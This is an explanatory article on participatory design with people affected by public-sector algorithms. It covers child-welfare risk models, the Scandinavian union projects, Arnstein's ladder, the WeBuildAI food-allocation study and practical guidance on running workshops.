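# Participatory design with people affected by public-sector algorithms: methods, limits and the decision not to build

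## Public-sector algorithms and the origins of participatory design

A public-sector algorithm is a computer system that a public body uses to make or inform decisions about people. It may be a simple scoring rule, or it may use machine learning, in which a computer derives the rule from past cases. Public bodies use or have considered using such systems to decide where to send police patrols, who gets housing or unemployment benefit, and which families to investigate for child abuse. Participatory design is an older tradition in which people who live or work with a technology share power over it, including, in principle, over its purpose. For public-sector algorithms, that means involving affected people, those the system helps to make decisions about, such as tenants, benefit claimants and parents under investigation. Frontline staff who must use the system are a separate group, although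 some people have been both caseworkers and investigated parents.

### How a predictive risk model works

Many of the disputed systems are predictive risk models. Developers train these models on past records to score how likely a person or family is to have a given outcome. In the United States, for example, child protection agencies had used checklists for decades to estimate how likely a family was to harm a child. From about 2015, models built with machine learning, such as the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, spread alongside the checklists. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes how a typical model works.

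The agency starts with administrative records that officials collected for other purposes: earlier reports about a family, their outcomes, and the family's demographics (usually without race). Some agencies add criminal, public-health or benefits records. The agency wants to predict which children will suffer abuse or neglect, but both terms are vague, and officials rarely observe either directly. The developers therefore choose a proxy for harm that does appear in the records, such as a child's removal from home. A learning algorithm finds the combination of recorded facts that best predicts that event in past cases. When a new report comes in, the software applies the same combination to the new family's records and shows a caseworker a score. The caseworker then makes the decision, which is usually whether or how to investigate.

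As of 2022, no American agency let the score alone determine the decision. Stapleton and colleagues add that the degree of automation varies, since managers can press workers to follow the score more closely in some cases than in others.

Choosing the proxy outcome settles a good deal of policy, even though it looks like a technical step. In a hypothetical example, teachers and neighbours have reported one family six times, but investigators never found cause to act. A second family has been reported once, after which a court placed a child in foster care for some months. A model that predicts further reports will tend to rank the first family higher, while one that predicts removals will tend to rank the second higher. More data will not show which ranking is right, because the models estimate different things, and which of these should prompt an investigation depends on what one thinks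 child protection is for.

Both proxy outcomes also reflect decisions by people and institutions, since someone must choose to make a report, and an agency and a court must choose to remove a child. If officials used to take children from poor families more readily than from rich families in similar circumstances, a model that predicts removals well will reproduce that difference. Benefits records can add to this bias because they don't include families that have never claimed benefits.

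Supporters of the models reply that caseworkers and checklists are less accurate and less consistent, which may well be true. But accuracy here means accuracy at predicting the proxy outcome, so the reply does not help with choosing a proxy. It also does not help with deciding what a score should trigger. Most agencies have used scores to direct investigations, while a few have begun to use them to offer services to families whom nobody has reported. A parent might accept the second use and reject the first.

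### What is different about the public sector

A parent cannot choose a different child-protection agency, and a person who depends on food assistance has no other provider, whereas someone who dislikes how one bank scores loan applications can try another. Public agencies can also act against people's will by taking a child, stopping a payment or monitoring someone.

A parent with an open child-protection case has something to lose by criticising the agency in a workshop. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that much of the writing on participatory AI assumes that the state answers to its citizens and that citizens have equal standing to make claims on it. Black residents under facial recognition in majority-Black cities, or families whose poverty counts towards a maltreatment score, mostly know the state through surveillance and the conditions it imposes.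 The argument is strongest for policing and child protection. It fits less well where an algorithm only sorts a queue for a service that people want, though even there people cannot choose another provider.

Public bodies also answer to voters, which gives affected people a political route that a private firm's customers lack. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised against an algorithm for assessing which children were at risk of getting involved in the juvenile justice system, and they blocked it. But the electorate is far larger than the group that any one system scores, and a majority may want more investigations or tougher fraud checks. An elected council can also claim a mandate that a dozen parents in a workshop do not have.

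### The Scandinavian union projects

Participatory design began in workplaces, where the dispute was between employees and employers. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to start its own research on computers. It worked with Kristen Nygaard, known to computer scientists as co-developer of SIMULA, the first object-oriented programming language (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996, *Participatory Design*). The project ran from 1971 to 1973. In *The Trade Unions*, Nygaard and Terje Bergo (1975) called it the first major research project in Norway that a union had conducted without the employers.

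In *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn, a veteran of the projects that followed, describes the project's false start. Two researchers and two union officials were to study planning systems, survey the union's goals and draw up demands, with local unions at four workplaces as reference groups. The union people found that they could not apply the results to their daily work, so the local unions began choosing the problems, and the researchers assisted them. Groups of members met for two to three hours at least twice a week, starting from problems that everyone on the shop floor knew. One group evaluated the company's computer-based planning systems, including one still under development.

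The project's lasting result was a new kind of contract. *Program Development as a Social Activity* (Nygaard, 1986) traces it to a local chemical workers' union at Askim, which demanded a "data agreement" in 1973 and signed one early in 1974 after long and difficult negotiations. In 1975 the national federations of unions and employers agreed on a general version, and the unions later reached similar agreements with the government and the municipalities. Management had to tell shop stewards about planned systems early enough for them to comment before decisions took effect, and in language that non-specialists could follow. Employees could elect a representative, the data shop steward, with access to all documents about the equipment and programs. By 1986 Norway, with four million people, had about 1,500 of these stewards. A 1977 law on the working environment backed the agreements with a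 general right to take part in planning such systems. Lecture slides from the University of Oslo's *Participatory Design* (2022) trace the participation duty in today's act back to Nygaard's work with the unions.

DEMOS, a Swedish successor, came closer to addressing whether a system should exist at all. In 1974 the State Railway's central administration told the union that a computer-based planning system, ISA-KLAR, was coming to its repair shops, including the locomotive shop in Örebro. The system broke repairs into small timed steps, such as fetching tools, going to the carriage, crawling into position and removing the cotter pin. Union representatives sat in management's project groups, but those groups never discussed how the shop should plan its work. In March 1976 the union set up its own investigation with 14 members. At first it wanted the DEMOS researchers only to check the timings.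 After discussion, the union and the researchers agreed that the threat to skilled work mattered much more, and they widened the inquiry to production planning as a whole. The group concluded that ISA-KLAR had to stop until an agreement governed its design and use. The national union backed the demand, and management officially accepted it. Repair workers then drew up an alternative in which teams planned their own work, and maintained that the shop could run well without the system.

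Örebro is a good example of participants widening the scope, the set of questions they may answer. They went from asking whether the numbers were right to asking whether a computer should direct the work in this way, and they did so outside management's process. Because the demand was conditional, Örebro is not a clear example of non-development, the decision not to build a proposed system.

DEMOS and its sister projects had suggested that there were limits to what unions could do with machines designed to suit employers. In the best-known project, UTOPIA, which ran from 1981 to the mid-1980s, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers in Sweden and Denmark therefore tried to design their own tools for newspaper page make-up and image processing. Lundin (2011), in *Designing Democracy*, stresses how much the project owed to its setting, since Swedish public bodies supplied most of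 the money and a state-owned company, Liber, developed the computer system. Formal system descriptions proved too abstract for the graphic workers, so the group built mock-ups. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, in *Co-operative Design*, recall wooden mice, a cardboard laser printer and paper menus, with which union members could carry out page make-up and so discover what they needed. The unions used the resulting requirements, published in 1983, in local bargaining.

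UTOPIA was less successful at changing working life. *The Collective Resource Approach* (Kraft and Bansler, 1992) reports that the Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet* bought the technology, but its management refused the new work organisation that went with it, and the journalists' union also opposed the experiment. Liber ran short of capital before it had a finished product. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1994), in *User Participation*, object that UTOPIA served one skilled craft. They found it hard to see any benefit in its work agreements for the women who typed in journalists' copy. A group can participate fully and still leave out neighbouring groups, which matters when deciding who counts as affected.

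### Leverage, and what happened without it

The workers' leverage came from the union, which existed before any design project and would outlast it. The union did not depend on the employer's goodwill, and it could run its own investigations and call in a national federation. Ehn considers this parallel, independent building of knowledge the most important condition for unions to take part in design, and holds that a participatory design process is not enough by itself. Pandey and Saxena likewise argue that participation counted because of a power structurally independent of the institution. Nygaard said more bluntly that employees got only as much influence as their unions' strength and competence allowed.

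Scandinavian workers had less influence than admirers abroad supposed. Sweden's codetermination law, in force from 1977, required employers to negotiate before major changes but let them make the final decision if talks failed. The Danish agreement, as Kraft and Bansler read it, obliged employers to give notice and hear the response, and workers could not strike while a collective agreement was in force. They conclude that the approach had not changed everyday practice in any major way, and that national unions distrusted it because it upset their settled dealings with employers. Their criticism is hard to dismiss because Ehn, an advocate of the approach, gives much the same account of the Swedish law. Still, the railway's management accepted the union's position on ISA-KLAR, although the law would have let management make the final decision. The right to be heard seems to have given workers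 more influence when a strong union supported them.

That backing was mostly missing in the United States. Kraft and Bansler put union membership at about 15% of American workers, against about 90% of private-sector workers in Scandinavia. They also observed American managers using words like "empowerment" for teams that management controlled. Pandey and Saxena argue that North American designers turned a political project into a method, and that the same happened to Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which ranks participation by how much power citizens hold. A similar shift happened in Scandinavia. Bødker and colleagues, looking back in 2000 on weaker unions at home, wrote that they had become "more of designers than of politicians". Bjerknes and Bratteteig date the change to the mid-1980s, when the pursuit of democracy fell to individual system developers with no professional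 organisation to support them in a conflict.

Public-sector algorithms also affect people outside the workforce, a problem that stronger unions would not solve. Nygaard's list of roles distinguishes operators, who work in a system, from customers, who deal with it briefly by choice or necessity, and bystanders, whom it affects indirectly. The data agreements represented operators, and the general agreement even defined personal data as data about people employed at the enterprise. In a child-protection agency, such an agreement would give caseworkers a steward but give nothing to parents, who have no labour to withdraw.

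Participatory action research, a parallel tradition, started with people outside that bargain. Those who live with a problem help to frame the research questions, carry out the inquiry and interpret the findings. In *Pedagogy of the Oppressed*, the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire proposed teaching adults to read by inquiring with them into the relations that kept them poor. In Colombia, the sociologist Orlando Fals Borda worked with a national peasant association on the Caribbean coast from 1972. Peasant activists set the research agenda in discussion with the researchers, who searched local archives and interviewed veterans of earlier land struggles. An artist sketched the testimony at meetings, and the audience corrected the drawings. The resulting comic-book histories went back to peasant assemblies while members were occupying large estates.

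Stapleton and colleagues count Freire among the influences on Scandinavian design. Pandey and Saxena treat Freire's tradition and the Scandinavian one as separate, and complain that design researchers cite only the Scandinavian. Fals Borda's work, like the Scandinavian projects, depended for its leverage on an organisation that the researchers did not own. His research network broke up in the mid-1970s, after disagreements with the leaders of the peasant movement, which was itself splitting under government repression.

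Designers of AI systems have since borrowed from both traditions, mostly without any such organisation. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) analysed 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory AI and interviewed 12 of the researchers. Most of the projects asked people for input on particular settings of a system but did not let them make the main design decisions. The researchers often wanted to give participants more control, but said timelines and resources constrained them.

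## How participatory design differs from consultation and co-design

Much of the work called participatory AI is closer to consultation or co-design. In consultation, a public body asks people for their views on a proposal but makes the decision itself. In co-design, people help shape a system, usually after someone else has decided to build it and what it is for. In participatory design, people can, in principle, also help decide the system's purpose.

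Authors use the terms "consultation", "co-design" and "participatory design" inconsistently. Delgado and colleagues separate co-design from participatory design mainly by politics, since co-design typically does not explicitly aim to challenge who holds power and focuses more on a particular product. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) treats co-design as one of many participatory practices. Saxena, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation*, list public consultations among participatory methods, alongside citizen panels and co-design workshops. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, counts a project as participatory only if its documents show some way for people to influence decisions. The same public hearing could therefore count as participatory under one definition but not another.

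Four questions are more informative than the label:

- What is open to decision? The scope may run from the wording of a letter, through the variables and the threshold, up to whether the system should exist.
- Who takes part? They may be affected people, frontline staff, proxies such as advocates, or a cross-section of the public. It also matters who chose them.
- When do they enter? They may arrive before the public body has defined the problem, during design, or after it has bought the system.
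- What must the public body do with the result? It may owe participants nothing, a reasoned reply, a negotiation or compliance.

Existing frameworks cover similar questions. Delgado and colleagues ask why participation is needed, what is open to discussion, who is involved and what form participation takes. They rate each answer on a scale from consulting people to letting them own the process. Mushkani summarises a typology by the political scientist Archon Fung as covering who participates, how they deliberate and what authority they hold.

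Timing should be assessed separately from scope, because people who are offered a broad say can still join after important decisions have been made. Saxena and colleagues note that most agencies cannot build AI systems themselves and buy them from vendors. They propose writing participation into the contracts, for example by requiring vendors to hold community workshops. This could well improve the design, but participants would join after the agency had decided to buy something. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), which examined how 37 participatory AI projects recruited people, also recorded when participants joined.

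### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known measure of participation deals mainly with what the public body is obliged to do. *A Ladder Of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) divides citizen power into eight rungs, with examples from Model Cities, an American federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and other federal programmes. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities.

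Arnstein called the bottom two rungs, manipulation and therapy, nonparticipation. In manipulation, officials put people on advisory committees to win their support. In therapy, officials treat the participants as the problem. Her example of therapy is a father whose baby died after a hospital doctor sent them home. He complained to the board of a local anti-poverty agency, which invited him to child-care sessions for parents but did not investigate the hospital.

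The middle rungs of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation are informing, consultation and placation, which she grouped as tokenism. Informing is a one-way flow of information from officials to citizens. Consultation gathers opinions through surveys, meetings and hearings, with no assurance that anyone will act on them. Placation gives citizens some influence, for instance through a few seats on a board, while officials keep the right to decide.

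Only the top three rungs count as citizen power. In a partnership, citizens and officials negotiate under rules that neither side can change alone. Philadelphia residents gained a partnership by threatening to protest against the city's grant application. Their organisation won five of the 11 seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own planners and organisers. No plan could go to the city council until the two sides had negotiated their differences. With delegated power, citizens have the dominant say, as in New Haven, where a neighbourhood corporation received $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant and held 11 of 21 board seats. Under citizen control, citizens run the programme outright. Arnstein thought no Model Cities programme could qualify, because the city council always had the final veto.

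Arnstein acknowledged that the ladder was a simplification, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither the poor nor the officials were a single bloc. Its main weakness as a measure is that it leaves out scope, the range of issues participants can address. Model Cities residents sat on planning committees for health, welfare, education, housing and unemployment. Arnstein still put most of these programmes at placation or lower, because residents could "advise or plan ad infinitum" while officials judged whether the advice was feasible. These placements reflect the residents' limited power but not their broad agenda. Conversely, benefit claimants with a binding vote on the wording of one letter, and no say in anything else, would stand near the top of the ladder. An agency that treated the rungs as a score could therefore raise its score by narrowing the agenda.

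One of Arnstein's examples shows why scope matters. Surveys in poor neighbourhoods repeatedly found that mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing their options and assumed a small request had the best chance. Arnstein suggests they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible.

Participation on a low rung of the ladder can still lead to change. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed consumer education. The residents explained that the storekeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The planners took this advice although they were free to ignore it. The ladder ranks participation by what citizens can insist on, which is a better guide to what will happen when officials dislike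 the advice.

### One system, four processes

Suppose a city benefits office plans to score each new claim for the likelihood of error or fraud. Claims that score above a threshold will go to an investigator, who can demand documents and withhold payment in the meantime. The table shows the different questions participants would typically face in each process, including a citizens' jury, in which randomly selected residents hear evidence, discuss it and make a recommendation.

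| Process | What participants would be asked | Who takes part | When they enter | What the office must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Do you have any comments on our plan to score claims? | Whoever responds | After the office has drafted the plan | Receive the comments; it keeps the decision |
| Co-design | Which facts should the score use, and how should we explain a check to the claimant? | Claimants and caseworkers whom the project team recruits | During design | Work with the results, within limits it has already set |
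| Participatory design | What is wrong with the way we check claims, and should a score be part of the answer? | Claimants, their organisations and frontline staff | Before the office has chosen a score | Share the decision, on terms agreed at the start |
| Citizens' jury | Should the city score claims and, if so, on what conditions? | Randomly selected residents | When the city convenes it, ideally before any purchase | Usually consider and answer the recommendation |

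A claimant who has moved three times in a year to get away from a violent partner might fear that the score will treat frequent moves as suspicious. In a consultation, her comment goes into a summary, and the office may or may not act on it. A co-design team could drop address changes from the variables. A participatory design group could go further and ask why the office looks for claimants' mistakes before it has fixed a confusing form. A jury might hear her as a witness, alongside a fraud investigator and the official responsible for the budget, and then decide how much weight to give her objection.

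The table describes what participatory design aims to do, but a workshop does not force an office to share a decision. The Swedish railway repair workers who halted a planning system had the support of a union, and benefit claimants would need some comparable leverage over the office.

Random selection has an advantage over a workshop of volunteers because the jury can claim to reflect the population that pays for benefits as well as the people who receive them. Deliberation also lets people change their minds. Delgado and colleagues report that deliberation theorists criticise preference polls for ignoring how people update their beliefs as they learn. But random selection may leave out affected people altogether. If 8% of adults claim the benefit, a purely random jury of 20 will contain no claimant about one time in five (0.92 to the power of 20 is roughly 0.19). Organisers can reserve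 seats for claimants, although the jury then reflects the public less closely. A jury is therefore better suited than a group of claimants to judging what the whole city will accept, but it is a poor substitute for asking claimants.

### How common each form is

Two counts give some idea of how often each form occurs, though neither is a sample of what public bodies do. For the 2023 survey, Delgado and colleagues searched the main computing-research library and leading AI conferences for terms such as "participatory design" and "co-design" combined with terms for AI. They kept 80 papers from fields including education, healthcare and public services. Two of the researchers then coded each paper for the goal, scope, participants and methods, and resolved disagreements by discussion.

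All 80 projects let people shape the user interface, such as how the system explains its output. Only eight involved them in shaping the system's scope and purpose, and eight accepted input on the model itself, such as its variables, optimisation target or decision threshold. Project leads chose the participants in 74 projects. Only 18 projects involved the same participants more than once, and three kept community members involved throughout.

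None of the 80 papers that Delgado and colleagues reviewed describes a project in which participants could rule out AI as a solution. This is partly because they selected papers that described the design of an AI system, and a group that had decided against AI would have had no design to describe. Their interviews are better evidence on this point, because researchers and practitioners said that often only how to deploy AI, and not whether to, was open for discussion. One practitioner conceded that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree with that as a general rule. A token exercise can use up people's time and crowd out a more serious one.

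The survey also found many projects that used proxies for affected people. Some teams asked policymakers to summarise what affected users would say, or asked teachers to play the part of children. One project on a health-counselling bot used actors trained to role-play patients. Such proxies may know a lot about a group, but relying on them leaves its members with no direct say.

Mushkani's 2026 repository holds 131 projects, 95 of them from an earlier review, and codes each by type of participation. The largest groups are community-led projects (39), co-design (26) and participatory governance (22), in which participants help oversee a system or set its rules. Only six are public consultations. Participants helped formulate the problem in 85 projects (65%), whereas only 10% of the projects in the 2023 survey involved people to shape scope and purpose.

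This is not good evidence of three years of progress. The repository leaves out user testing that gave people no influence over decisions, which makes weak forms of participation scarce in it. It relies on public web pages, found mainly through searches in English and German, and half of the projects are in North America or Europe. Being present when a team formulates a problem is also a looser standard than having a say over the system's purpose. Mushkani warns against treating the figures as estimates of prevalence. Pandey and Saxena, writing in the same year, still describe most projects as consultative, but they cite the 2023 survey for this and add no new count.

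In both datasets, participants seldom helped build the model. Of the 131 projects in Mushkani's repository, 16 involved them in training it and nine in developing it. These proportions are close to the eight in 80 that Delgado and colleagues found. The published record suggests that research projects mostly consulted people and that some community-led alternatives exist, but the share of government systems that went through any of these processes is unknown.

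### WeBuildAI: participants build the model

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the most thorough attempts to involve people in designing the model itself. Staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors at 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, designed an algorithm to recommend which organisations should receive surplus food. The nonprofit's problem resembles that of a public agency with something scarce to allocate. Shops call with surplus food, a dispatcher picks an organisation such as a food pantry to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations, and 20% of recipient organisations were getting 70% of the food. The 23 participants received $10 an hour, and 15 of them completed all the individual sessions over a year.

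Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions that showed two imaginary recipients and asked which should get a donation. The recipients differed on up to eight factors, including travel time, the poverty rate of the neighbourhood and the number of weeks since the last donation. From these answers, software estimated a weight for each factor. A recipient's value to participant *i* is then

*μᵢ(x) = βᵢ · x*

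where *x* is the list of facts about the recipient and *βᵢ* is the list of that participant's weights. The software multiplies each fact by its weight and adds up the results.

In the next session, participants wrote their own scoring rules by assigning points to each factor. They later compared these rules with the trained model, looked at cases where the two disagreed, and chose the one that better represented their views. Ten of the 15 chose the trained model and five chose their own rules. On 50 new comparisons, the trained models matched between 56% and 94% of a participant's answers, depending on the participant.

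For each donation, each chosen model then ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda rule, a standard voting method, combines the rankings. With *m* recipients, the one in position *k* receives *m* − *k* points. Suppose one model ranks a shelter first, a pantry second and a school third, while another ranks the pantry first, the school second and the shelter third. The shelter gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, the pantry 1 + 2 = 3 and the school 0 + 1 = 1, so the pantry comes first. A dispatcher sees the top 12 recipients, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and makes the final choice.

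Participants also helped decide how much each vote should count. All but one thought influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each of their models carried about 15% of the votes, compared with 3% for the model of each of the eight recipient representatives.

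Lee and colleagues tested the result on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, on which 0 means every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means one gets them all, fell from 68 under human dispatchers to 42. The median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, and more food went to poorer areas. These figures come from a simulation, which did not test how dispatchers would have used the recommendations. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but learned from the process that the volunteers' models varied widely. Although participants generally came to trust the organisation more, one volunteer trusted it less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and food access.

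How people were asked affected their answers. One staff member favoured poverty and income when writing rules, but travel time when comparing options in pairs. Preferences also change after the sessions end, and Delgado and colleagues warn that a model trained on someone's choices can become outdated. Not everyone has a preference to record. In Mushkani's *The urban right to AI* (2026), Montréal residents judged images from two versions of an image generator, and 1,100 of their 2,100 judgements were neutral.

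WeBuildAI gives participants much more influence than consultation does, because their models directly produce the recommendations, but its scope is that of co-design. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm before the sessions began, to reduce its dispatchers' workload and to spread donations more evenly. The researchers chose the factors, keeping those that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and that had reliable data. A participant could give travel time no weight, but could not add a factor outside the list. Because the models could rank only recipients, participants could not use them to vote for dispatchers to carry on without an algorithm, perhaps with more colleagues.

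Later papers have mostly cited the project for its achievements. *Power to the People?* (2022) cites it as an example of participation in building algorithms that serve communities, and *The Right to AI* (2025) treats it as evidence that participation can align a system's outputs with local values. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests its voting method as one way to govern AI systems assembled from many contributors' models. Anyone who uses this method will have to decide separately who gets a model and whether having no system is an option.

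The people who ate the food distributed by 412 Food Rescue did not get a model. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally did not know where their food came from and that, for privacy reasons, the nonprofit did not have their contact details. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. The researchers acknowledged the gap and planned to include clients in a later version.

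## Planning and running a workshop

Before a workshop starts, the organiser settles who will run it, who will be invited and what the public body will do with the answer. These decisions determine most of what the workshop can achieve. In the earlier example, a city benefits office plans to score new claims for error or fraud. A university team or a claimants' group might want to find out what claimants think of the plan, and want their answer to have some influence on the office's decision.

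### Partner and timing

The organiser can work with the benefits office or independently of it. As a partner, the office can provide technical documents, release staff for interviews and act on the result. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, studied an algorithm that ranks homeless people for scarce housing in a US county. They reached frontline staff through a data analyst at the county and met county officials several times to check that their explanation of the system was accurate. In a partnership, though, claimants may think the organiser works for the office, and the office may want to edit the questions. Kuo's team told participants that it worked independently of the county.

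An independent organiser can ask anything, but may have to guess how the score works, and officials don't have to read the findings. Stapleton, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Who Has an Interest in "Public Interest Technology"?*, leave open when researchers should work with a local government and when they should oppose it. They note that some of the most pressing evidence of injustice has come from research alongside frontline officials, but warn that efforts to build trust in a government can exclude people it has harmed. A reasonable middle course is a short written agreement in which the office supplies documents and a named contact, and the organiser controls the questions, the notes and the right to publish. An office that won't sign would probably have ended the partnership after an unwelcome result.

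Timing involves a similar trade-off. Before the office buys anything, the whole plan can still change, but people have to react to a system that does not exist yet. Afterwards they can criticise an actual system in detail, but the office has already spent money on it. Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, argue that teams tend to discuss technical limits late, when they have already invested in an idea and are reluctant to consider others. Mushkani likewise wants participation in city AI to start at commissioning and procurement, rather than being limited to feedback after deployment.

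*Participatory AI* (2025), which compares several Scandinavian projects, reports that early participation lowered later costs. In the Wikinsert project, discussions with the community led the project to reject automation in favour of a tool that assists people, so the developers did not build features that nobody wanted. That was a choice between two kinds of tool outside the public sector, so it is weak evidence of whether a benefits office would drop its plan altogether. If the office answers each suggestion by pointing to the contract, the organiser has come too late, and the next real opportunity may be when the contract comes up for renewal.

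### Whom to invite

Advocates and service providers are easier to recruit than claimants. They have seen many cases, and they risk less by speaking. But their views can differ from those of the people they serve. When Kuo and colleagues explained that the housing algorithm ignored race, a worker at a nonprofit asked how anyone could call it equitable. Several people with experience of homelessness, including an African American participant who was homeless at the time, instead wanted a process that ignored race. A workshop with only service providers would have missed this disagreement.

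How organisers recruit also affects who comes. On the advice of local experts, Kuo's team approached homeless people through county workers and service providers who already knew them. This helps with trust but favours people in touch with services. For *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, a study of crime mapping in Milwaukee, Haque, Saxena and colleagues (2024) instead put flyers in coffee shops, community centres and libraries across the city, and posted in online groups. Of their 60 participants, 29 were aged 18 to 21 and 21 were full-time students. They also approached about eight police departments and recruited seven officers.

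Many affected people will not respond to an invitation about an algorithm they have never heard of. *PACE* (Hassan, Asad and colleagues) cites a survey in which fewer than 10% of the public knew about a city's use of AI. A flyer with the question "Has the benefits office ever stopped your payment?" should reach more affected people than one about automated decision-making. Recruitment has failed if most participants already sit on one of the office's advisory panels, even if the group looks varied on paper.

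The organiser has to decide whether claimants and staff should meet together. In a joint session, claimants can learn why a check takes six weeks, and caseworkers can learn how the wait affects a family with no money coming in. But a claimant may not speak freely in front of someone who can stop the payments. Rank causes the same difficulty among staff. One frontline worker told Kawakami and colleagues that social workers are good advocates for their clients but not for themselves, and suggested that they first meet separately, write down their concerns and take these to a joint meeting. The same worker wanted attendance to be compulsory for frontline staff, because volunteers would be a self-selected group. Requiring attendance may be fair for paid staff, but it would be a bad idea for claimants, who could reasonably think their benefit depended on it.

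Where one group has power over another, the best default seems to be meeting each group separately before bringing them together. The joint meeting has gone wrong if claimants who talked freely the week before now only agree with others.

### Pay and protection

Kuo's team paid each participant $60, as county staff with experience of such work had recommended, for a session that lasted 108 minutes on average. Community advocates who worked with Kawakami and colleagues also asked to be paid. If participants claim benefits, the payment may count as income, and failing to declare it could trigger the kind of check that the workshop is about. The organiser should therefore get a written answer from the benefits office beforehand on whether the payment counts, or pay in a form that the rules exempt.

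Confidentiality matters most when the agency is a partner. The organiser can keep the contact list apart from the notes, refuse to tell the agency who attended, and publish demographic details only in aggregate, as Kuo's team did. In a small town, removing names may not be enough, since a caseworker could recognise a claimant by the details of one eviction. The agency should also promise in writing not to use anything said in the workshop in a claimant's case. No organiser can promise complete secrecy, because the law may require some professionals to report suspected child abuse. Participants need to know about such limits before they start talking.

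People may also disclose more than they meant to. The housing county had dropped a questionnaire partly because officials feared that answering its questions, such as whether applicants had exchanged sex for money, could retraumatise people. Kuo's materials told the story of an invented, gender-neutral character, so that participants could say what "they" would need and decide when to bring in their own lives.

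Longer projects need support for participants as well as a careful script. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes workshops in which participants labelled news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The team held a weekly hour when participants could discuss difficult articles, ask for advice or just talk, and participants supported one another in a group chat. Benefit scoring is a less harrowing subject, but a parent who describes losing a child to foster care may need similar support. It is a bad sign if participants feel they must recount their worst experiences to have their opinions taken seriously.

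### The mandate

*Deciding how to respond* (2025), a framework for policymakers who are considering an AI system, gives a useful list of documents to prepare. Terms of reference set the scope, the timetable, and the authority and limits of the discussion. Separate papers explain the choice of participants, the reasons for appointing each facilitator, and the rules of the process, including what happens if it breaks down.

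For a public-sector algorithm, the terms should answer two further questions: whether participants may recommend having no system, and who must reply. For the benefits office, they might read as follows:

> Participants may recommend that the office not score claims. The director of benefits will publish a reply within 60 days, accepting or rejecting each recommendation with reasons. The office will not sign a contract for a scoring system before then.

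The last sentence does the most to protect the participants' influence. Without it, the office could buy the system before the organiser has finished writing up the notes. Some places legally require officials to respond, but elsewhere they have that duty only if someone puts it in writing.

An office may refuse to let a workshop consider having no system, sometimes for a good reason, such as a national law that requires some form of automated check. A workshop with a narrow scope can still improve the letters that claimants receive or remove a harmful variable. The invitation should state the limit so that people can decide whether to give two hours of their time. A vague mandate is worse than a narrow one, and it usually fails when a participant asks whether the group can reject the system and the facilitator does not know.

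Officials may also object that a group can reject a score without taking responsibility for fraud or the backlog of claims. The organiser can respond by asking participants who recommend against the system what the office should do about the original problem. They should not have to produce a costed alternative, since the office did not ask its vendor to prove that every other option was worse.

### An agency-side procedure: the Situate AI Guidebook

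Public bodies can consider some of these questions before they approach claimants. Kawakami and colleagues designed the Situate AI Guidebook to help agency staff decide whether to develop or deploy a proposed AI tool, and on what conditions. Most earlier toolkits for responsible AI did not address whether to build a tool.

The team contacted 19 American human-services agencies, of which five replied and four took part. It also worked with three community advocacy groups. The 32 participants were seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline workers and 11 community advocates. The agencies could provide only a few frontline workers, so some of the seven were social-work students with field experience. Between November 2022 and June 2023 the researchers held 25 sessions, 21 of them with one person. Agency workers first described a real decision about an AI tool. Participants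 then chose a scenario, such as whether to adopt another agency's algorithm, and listed the questions people ought to discuss. A researcher wrote these on digital sticky notes. Participants saw earlier participants' questions only after listing their own, and could then criticise or add to them.

The result was 132 questions under four headings: 52 on goals and intended use, 38 on social and legal matters, 18 on data and modelling, and 24 on how the agency would govern the tool. One question is what evidence the agency has that the problem exists. Another is what new problems the tool would cause elsewhere if it worked perfectly. An analyst's story shows why this second question is useful. The agency's leaders wanted a model to find fraud where nobody suspected any, and the analyst thought they saw it as a "cool thing we could do". The analysts tried to talk them out of it because the model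 would have produced many false alarms and more referrals than investigators could handle.

The procedure has four stages:

1. A facilitator chooses the topics and the people who should attend.
2. The group discusses a selection of questions. The facilitator records disagreements and notes where the group needs more information.
3. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any remaining tasks, and the main counter-arguments with a response to each.
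4. The agency publishes the report, holds public meetings, opens an online forum for anonymous comments, and publishes what it will do about the concerns people raise.

The researchers first planned to require consensus before an agency could proceed. Participants said this was impractical because staff have different values and goals, so the published version makes disagreements visible without resolving them. This is more honest, but a leader who wants the tool can still go ahead after reading the counter-arguments.

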